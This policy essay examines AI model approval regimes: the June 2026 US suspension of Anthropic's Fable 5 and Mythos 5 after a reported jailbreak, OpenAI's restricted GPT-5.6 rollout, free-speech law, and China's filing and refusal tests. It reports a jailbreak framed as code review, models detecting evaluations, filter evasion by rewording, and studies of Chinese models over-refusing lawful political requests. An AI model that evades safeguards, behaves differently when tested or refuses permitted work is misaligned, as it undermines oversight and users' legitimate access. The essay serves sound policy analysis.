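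Under a list of banned models, any model may run until officials find a reason to ban it. The translation model runs at once, and the university can correct its mistakes the same afternoon. The agent also runs at once, because a new model cannot be on a list of known dangers. Officials can ban it after a bad test result or an incident, but by then it may have done serious damage. The company could also retrain it slightly and call it a new model, unless the ban covered modified versions. A ban list is therefore useful against models that officials already know to be dangerous, but does little to prevent harm from new ones.

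Automatic approval fits the three arguments best, since all three apply to the agent and none to the translation model. It depends on a measure of capability, though, and every available measure has faults. Officials could go by a model's size or training FLOP, but neither accounts for the capability an operator can add at inference.

They could also use pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on this loss, and not cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning,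 the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. An ordinary chatbot and a frontier agent could therefore start from the same pre-trained model, with the same loss, but differ greatly in what they can do.

Officials could test the finished model instead. Tests can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Even privileged access does not remove the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers study how much AI was speeding up its work. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible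 interpretations. An approval body might have a legal right to publish more, but it would find the evidence just as hard to interpret.

These faults matter for models close to the threshold, but they matter little for the translation model, which is far below it. The approval body could set the threshold well below the point of danger and send doubtful cases to full review, though this would delay some harmless models.

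Aguirre has published the most detailed version of such a system. He sorts models by autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (the range of tasks) and intelligence, which he counts as strong if a model matches human experts. A model that is weak in all three needs no approval. The Ghanaian model would qualify unless it translated as well as a professional. It would then count as strong in one quality, and national authorities might ask for a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to use. The agent is strong in all three, so national authorities would have to approve the company's safety plan before training and a much more demanding safety case before deployment. That safety case would have to cover an off switch that nobody can remove. If the agent exceeded either of Aguirre's limits on computation, nobody could run it until governments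 agreed internationally to raise the limits.

The medical chatbot built on Apertus falls between the two examples. It can discuss almost anything, but it only answers questions, so Aguirre's system would probably treat it as strong in generality alone. If the hospital group then let it order blood tests and change prescriptions without asking a doctor, the weights would stay the same, but the chatbot would be more autonomous and the group would need independent audits as well as a safety case. An approved-model list with a single entry for those weights would cover both versions. To distinguish them, the approval body would have to specify which tools the model may use and how much computing it may have, so it would be regulating each service as well as the model.

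## How the United States held back AI models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted AI models much as supporters of model approval propose, but without pooled chips or a treaty. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using. Two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit a new family of models to about 20 organisations at first. Both restrictions ended within three weeks.

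### An order that disclaims licensing

On 2 June, President Trump had set out a policy on new models in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate any model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

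The same section includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer withholds authority for a licensing system but does not forbid one. A later section of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and specifies that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A company therefore could not use the disclaimer against an agency that acted under export law, a situation that arose ten days later.

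### From a rule about nationality to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

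Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company cited in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

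The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before making the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was. American officials treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the rule applied even to a Canadian student in Boston or to Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The letter took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the models, including Americans', and kept its other models online.

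An approval body could easily cause the same problem. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a cloud company could probably verify its big customers' identities, but Fable 5 was a consumer product that, according to Anthropic, had hundreds of millions of users. If an approval body approved a model for citizens of some countries but not others, any operator without identity checks would likewise have to break the rule or close the service.

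### The dispute over the jailbreak

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that it understood the government was worried about the jailbreak, and that it had received only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the model had found a few minor flaws that experts already knew about, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

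Anthropic later tested this claim. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders would, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

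Anthropic also objected to the standard the decision implied. It suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled a model whenever somebody found a narrow jailbreak, the leading developers could release nothing new.

Officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the flaw and the company's response to it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same report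 said the jailbreak unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, which Anthropic denies. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a separate concern that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of those was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

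The government had serious reasons to act quickly. If a jailbreak had given the public access to the model's full abilities, criminals could have attacked banks or power grids before any committee could meet to consider the risk. Anthropic had itself argued that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and a company selling a new product is not the best judge of whether to withdraw it. However, the public evidence about what the jailbreak could do favours Anthropic, partly because the government published none.

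The letter was also a poor response to the jailbreak, because it placed no restriction on American users, and an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. A rule about nationality makes more sense as a response to Chinese access. Officials may also have restricted foreigners simply because export controls were the law they had available, and those apply to foreigners.

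Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recounts that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the June decision, but without published criteria, outsiders could not check whether officials would have treated another company the same way. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration, but did not explain how anyone would measure the level.

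### The legal power behind the letter

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the department's regulations let it notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular exports. Commerce had often sent these private notices, called "is informed" letters, to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains.

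The letters are also quick to issue. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, said in remarks reported by S&P Global that Commerce does not need their formal agreement to send a letter. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

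It is doubtful that the law applied. People use Fable 5 remotely and never receive its weights. Export-control experts told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the regulations do not cover this kind of remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves without identifying any controlled information they might produce. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground".

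In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, members of Congress asked what criteria the department used, how long a decision would take and who in the administration could restore access. They also asked whether other developers would receive similar letters and whether the department would consult the public before applying the control generally.

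A company that runs a model for hundreds of millions of people should not need a member of Congress's help to find out who can lift a ban on it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could still allow an emergency suspension. For example, officials might have to give reasons within a few days, and an independent reviewer could then decide whether the suspension should continue. The delay would be no longer than in June, and the company would know what it had to fix.

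### How Anthropic got its models back

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Everyone else still needed a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

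In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models and to tell officials about malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for joint research.

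The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests in everyday programming. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, programmers accepted a less helpful service to protect against something Anthropic considered routine defensive work. Because the classifier is separate from the model, a list of approved models that identified only Fable 5's weights would not have distinguished the service that officials stopped from the one they allowed to return.

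The shutdown ended after 19 days, when users got Fable 5 back. But the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* that Lutnick's letter reserved the government's rights, and it advises companies to decide in their contracts who would pay if the controls returned. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to further partners, but it continued to coordinate with officials over which ones should receive it.

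### GPT-5.6 and the approval that nobody gave

Anthropic's models were still under export controls when the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Information reported that Altman wrote in a memo the next day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the White House's cyber and science offices, and called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

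The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI put it more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and the government gave feedback.

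The security concern was again hacking. OpenAI called Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. This kept it below OpenAI's "critical" level. The company acknowledged that tests cannot capture every way of using a model and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. The preview also held back Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public. It is unclear whether officials insisted on this or OpenAI chose it.

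CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release, and OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July. A White House official rejected the "green light" description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

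Both accounts can be accurate. No licensing law obliged OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it was in effect asking for permission, whatever the government calls it. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's models off the market within hours, and a person familiar with that episode told Axios afterward that "companies will not screw with the White House". OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the default, and that it had agreed because this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

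The informal process gave officials time to test a powerful model and kept the public waiting only 13 days, whereas a formal licensing system might have taken much longer. But nobody outside the discussions could see what had happened. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman mentions "many changes" without describing any of them. The government did not publish a standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet. A formal licence refusal would have given OpenAI a decision to challenge. Under the informal process, a customer whose name drew unfavourable feedback would have had nothing to appeal against, and might never have known that officials had discussed it.

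### The August framework

The framework called for by the June order was supposed to make these dealings more regular. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete and explained the decision not to publish it, saying the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also notes that the order classifies the threshold for covered models but not the framework. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

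The framework's known contents come from people briefed at those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Companies may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably in nearly finished form, and officials from several agencies review it together. The framework excludes open-weight models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release.

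During the review, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use a model while the government examined it. If so, the framework covers internal use of the kind that contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Rules for public products would miss such use. However, the limit applies only during the review, and a developer can avoid it by not submitting the model.

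Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained of "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan reports that Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian leadership, argued that the work belonged in an agency that people could see and question. Officials have a fair reason to keep the hacking tests classified, because developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn what the government looks for. That reason does not apply to the deadlines, the grounds for a decision or the way to contest one.

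These accounts date from August, and officials may have changed the terms since. The framework described then does not solve the June problem. A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, but Commerce can still send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Taking part may not help much either. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch, but officials stopped the model three days after it came out. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known the release date and had not objected.

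### From one government to an international pool

Anthropic switched off its own models after receiving a letter from the government, which controlled none of the chips. The letter was enough because the company kept the weights private, operated under American law and chose to comply. A pool would matter most where those conditions are absent. Inspectors at a monitored site could stop a model whose operator refused to cooperate, or an open-weight model with no single owner to receive a letter. The events of June 2026 provide no evidence about how well that would work.

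An international agreement may not work as quickly either. The Commerce Department could act within a day because it could decide alone. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could block a suspension that hurt its own companies. With an approved-model list, disagreement would instead keep new models off, because both countries would have to consent. A government could then keep a rival's model out of use by never replying.

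Users who lost Fable 5 in June could also turn to an older Claude model or to a competitor, and American organisations could press for Fable 5's return. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. People in other countries lost the service through a decision their governments had no part in. If a pool held most of the chips that could run such models, a refusal by the pool would leave users with fewer alternatives, and a small developer would have fewer allies than Anthropic did.

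Neither case can show whether the restrictions prevented an attack. The government published no evidence that anyone had used the jailbreak to cause harm, and Anthropic knew of no such harm. But one would also expect no known harm if officials had acted in time. An approval body would face the same difficulty in every year without a disaster, because supporters could credit its controls while critics called them unnecessary.

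## Whether approving models means licensing speech

The American officials who held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 gave hacking as their reason, not the models' answers about politics. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, a libertarian opinion piece, nevertheless called the order against Anthropic an unambiguous violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution. The same objection applies to any body that approves models on pooled chips. It has three steps:

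1. People seek and express ideas through AI models.
2. An operator cannot serve a model without the approval body's permission.
3. People therefore need official permission before they can speak, which amounts to a licensing system for speech.

### Speaking through a model

The first step is hard to dispute as a description of how people use AI. For example, a student might ask a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, or a campaigner might use one to draft a leaflet. But it is false for some models, such as one that only steers a warehouse robot. An approval body could refuse that model without affecting anyone's speech.

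Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member countries, protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium they choose. The right belongs to the person using the chatbot, so nobody has to decide whether software can speak. A nurse in Accra who asks the hospital group's medical chatbot about a drug is seeking information, and Switzerland, Ghana and Indonesia have all joined the treaty. But the United States ratified it with a declaration that people cannot enforce it directly in American courts, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Those two governments would control the approval body if it copied the draft by Scher and colleagues.

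American law is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot maker after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, the federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to the free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that she tied her refusal to the early stage of the case and did not hold that output is unprotected. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could consider the question. A Georgia state court had suggested that chatbot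 output could be expressive speech, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025).

Several court cases in 2026 bore on this question. In July a judge ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In August a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects platforms' decisions to block other people's posts but not their decisions to recommend them, according to Techdirt's critical account, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). A widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University is arguing that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment against her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free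 Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

These suits concern alleged past harm. A court could let them all proceed and still stop the government from deciding in advance which models may run, because American law limits prior restraint, which forbids speech before it occurs, much more strictly than penalties afterwards. A dispute in Minnesota is closer to model approval. The state banned software that undresses people in photographs, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block the law. In *strict scrutiny*, Masnick and Gellis consider such software harmful but think the law is far too broad.

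The best argument for protecting model output is that a government could otherwise ban chatbots that criticise it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in *Garcia* with another organisation, makes this argument. Output can also reflect the choices of the people who built the model and of those who use it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that output is speech rather than conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government determine what AI may produce. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on a model having rights of its own.

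Another argument is that computer code is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A district court held in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeal court agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on it. But the court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. The Sixth Circuit also held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

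The Garrison Center argues that code is speech and models are code, so models are speech. It relies on the Ninth Circuit's opinion without mentioning that the opinion was withdrawn. The comparison is also weak. Cryptographers read source code to learn one another's ideas, but people don't learn ideas by reading the 70 billion weights of Apertus, and the panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The *Bernstein* cases are more useful as a warning about licensing. The panel objected that officials had no firm deadline or clear standards for deciding on Bernstein's application, and that courts could not review a refusal.

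American export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation, which gives open-weight models a further argument in their favour. The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog links this exemption to the First Amendment value of free access to information. An approval body that stopped Apertus from running would restrict the use of a model its makers had already published.

### When a permit becomes censorship

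Whether the second step of the objection holds depends on the rule. It holds for an approved-model list, at least on the monitored chips, but not for a list of banned models, or for existing models under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Even under an approved-model list, people denied one model might be able to express the same ideas through another. American courts give weight to such alternatives when a rule applies regardless of what people say, but much less when it depends on what they say.

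The third step needs more support, because a required approval can come before speech without being a licence to speak. A cinema needs a fire inspection before it shows a film, and Maryland also used to require approval of the film from a board of censors. Only the board judged the film's content.

Two Supreme Court cases show how courts might treat a requirement to get approval before running AI models. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, which had nothing to do with the books. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed. A chatbot needs chips roughly as a newspaper needs ink and paper, so a permit that singled out chatbots would be open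 to challenge even if officials never read the chatbots' answers. A permit required for every very large AI workload, including robotics and drug design, would be easier to defend.

If officials do judge content, the leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the board, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It did not forbid advance review of films, but it demanded three safeguards:

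- The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be short.
- The court must decide promptly.

A simple approved-model list would meet none of these conditions. A model could not run until officials approved it, they could take as long as they liked, and the developer would have to challenge a refusal. If the approving body copied the appeals procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the challenge would go to a council of governments instead of a court.

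The court applies a lighter test to permit systems that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit system for large gatherings in a park without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Officials still had to follow clear standards, and applicants needed access to a court. This gives the designers of an approval body a practical reason to keep content out of its criteria.

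American judges could stop American officials from enforcing an international body's decisions, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. They could not overrule the body itself, so their ruling would not help a patient in Jakarta whose chatbot runs near Zurich.

Article 19 sets a test that applies more widely. A government may restrict expression only through law, and only when necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, adds that the law must be precise and not give officials unlimited discretion. The government must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

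Preventing a biological attack is plainly a permitted aim. An approved-model list would be harder to justify as necessary, because it would hold back even the Ghanaian translation model. Automatic approval for weak models would prevent the same attacks and restrict much less speech.

### China's filing system

China already has an approval system that covers content. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require public AI services in mainland China to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They prohibit content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Companies and universities that develop or use AI without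 offering it to the public are exempt. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

Chinese law calls this procedure filing, not licensing, but the difference matters little to companies that offer public services. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, may take down public services that have not filed.

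The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, set out how to test a service. They list 31 risks. Eight come under socialist values, a heading that also includes terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers. A company rejects any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly. Testers draw a sample from each bank.

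| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a general chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics. Its answers must not harm the country's image. Companies must also have a procedure for repeating the assessment after an important update.

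Officials also test models themselves by asking political questions, including questions about President Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. An employee at a Hangzhou company said the process took months of trial and error. This reporting predates the current standard. The American researchers who translated the standard think it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

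By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings. Another 955 applications that use a filed model had registered with local offices. The national total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so regulators completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026. Each service must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number. The notice counts only successes, so it does not show how many companies gave up or changed their models to pass.

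### What Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the others less than 3 per cent. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

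The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so lower quality or greater caution in the Chinese models does not fully explain it. But most of the models dated from 2023, and Pan and Xu warn that the comparison does not prove that regulation caused the gap. The Chinese model that refused least came out before the 2023 measures took effect, which fits the regulatory explanation, but its academic origins might also explain its openness.

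Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more recent experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four leading Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 per cent of those set in an invented place. For instance, Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but redirected the user to official channels when the petition was in China.

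American models showed a weaker form of the same pattern, with refusal rates of 23 per cent for China and zero for the foreign democracy. The Chinese models' gap shrank considerably when Liu and colleagues made the requests in Chinese, but the models then gave evasive answers more often, which a count of refusals does not include.

Training data, as well as filing rules, may lead a model to repeat the official line. *State media control influences large language models* found that extra training on Chinese state media made an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. This could happen even in a country with no approval system. Companies may also make their models refuse more requests than the rules require, because an unlawful answer could harm them far more than an unhelpful one.

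Whatever the cause, a model's political refusals can persist when its weights are used in other countries. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which the political refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to distilled models, which are trained on its output.

China's experience cannot show that a body limited to catastrophic risk would end up censoring politics, because the Chinese government wanted to control political content from the start. Chinese developers also have no independent court that could overturn a refusal. The system offers little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control over AI, and the rules exempt internal use, which can be the most dangerous.

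The case does show that the same procedure can test refusals on almost any subject. An approval body could replace the forbidden political questions with questions about growing pathogens, and a later government could restore the political ones. If the body kept its questions secret, as the US government does with its hacking tests, outsiders might not notice the change. Independent reviewers could reduce that risk if they could see all the questions and publish the share on each subject.

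### Criteria that ignore viewpoint

Supporters of model approval can reply that the approving body could consider only whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen, and ignore which side the model or its users take in any dispute.

This would prevent the most obvious abuse but would not remove every legal problem. American courts distinguish rules about viewpoint, such as a ban on criticising the government, from rules about subject matter, such as a ban on discussing elections at all. Both normally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A ban on explaining how to make a weapon applies regardless of viewpoint, but it is still a rule about subject matter.

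The free-speech objection is weak for a model that designs DNA sequences for vaccine research. Examiners could ask it to give a harmless virus a property that would be dangerous in another virus, then score it on whether the designs worked in a laboratory. Two examiners who disagreed about abortion, vaccines or the Chinese government should reach the same result. The model's output is also closer to a component than to an opinion. Refusing to approve the model would still deprive researchers of a useful tool.

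A general chatbot that can explain in plain language how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium is a harder case, because its output is instruction that a person can learn from. American law allows some restrictions on instruction. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

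Those cases concerned known recipients or a finished article. An approval body would judge a model before anyone had asked it anything, and nearly all its users would ask about something other than biological weapons. Refusing the whole chatbot because of a few possible answers would also block its harmless ones. A narrower decision would let the chatbot run on condition that the operator blocked help with such weapons.

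That condition has problems too. The operator's filter would have to read users' questions, which would reduce their privacy. Officials would also be helping to decide what the chatbot may discuss. The newsletter speechmap makes this complaint in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* about the safety filters Fable 5 had when it returned in July. The Commerce Department had reviewed those filters' thresholds without a published standard. The filter might also fail to stop the people it is meant to stop. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and in preliminary results the models then complied with about three quarters of them. If filters on biological weapons were as easy to get around, they would hinder curious students more than determined terrorists, and a government would struggle to show that they were necessary.

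An approval body could borrow from the Chinese standard, which fails a general model that refuses more than 5 per cent of permitted questions. It could set a similar limit for legitimate questions about biology, including contested ones such as whether a pandemic began in a laboratory or whether governments should ban research that makes viruses more infectious. A model that avoided the whole subject would then risk failing, and the published results would show whether the rule was suppressing debate.

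The approach does not work for a model that can run persuasion campaigns. Such a model might study millions of voters, write a different message for each, post through thousands of accounts and adjust the messages according to the replies. A foreign intelligence service could use it to manipulate an election, but a health ministry could use it to promote vaccination, and an opposition party with little money could use it to compete with a government that owns the television stations.

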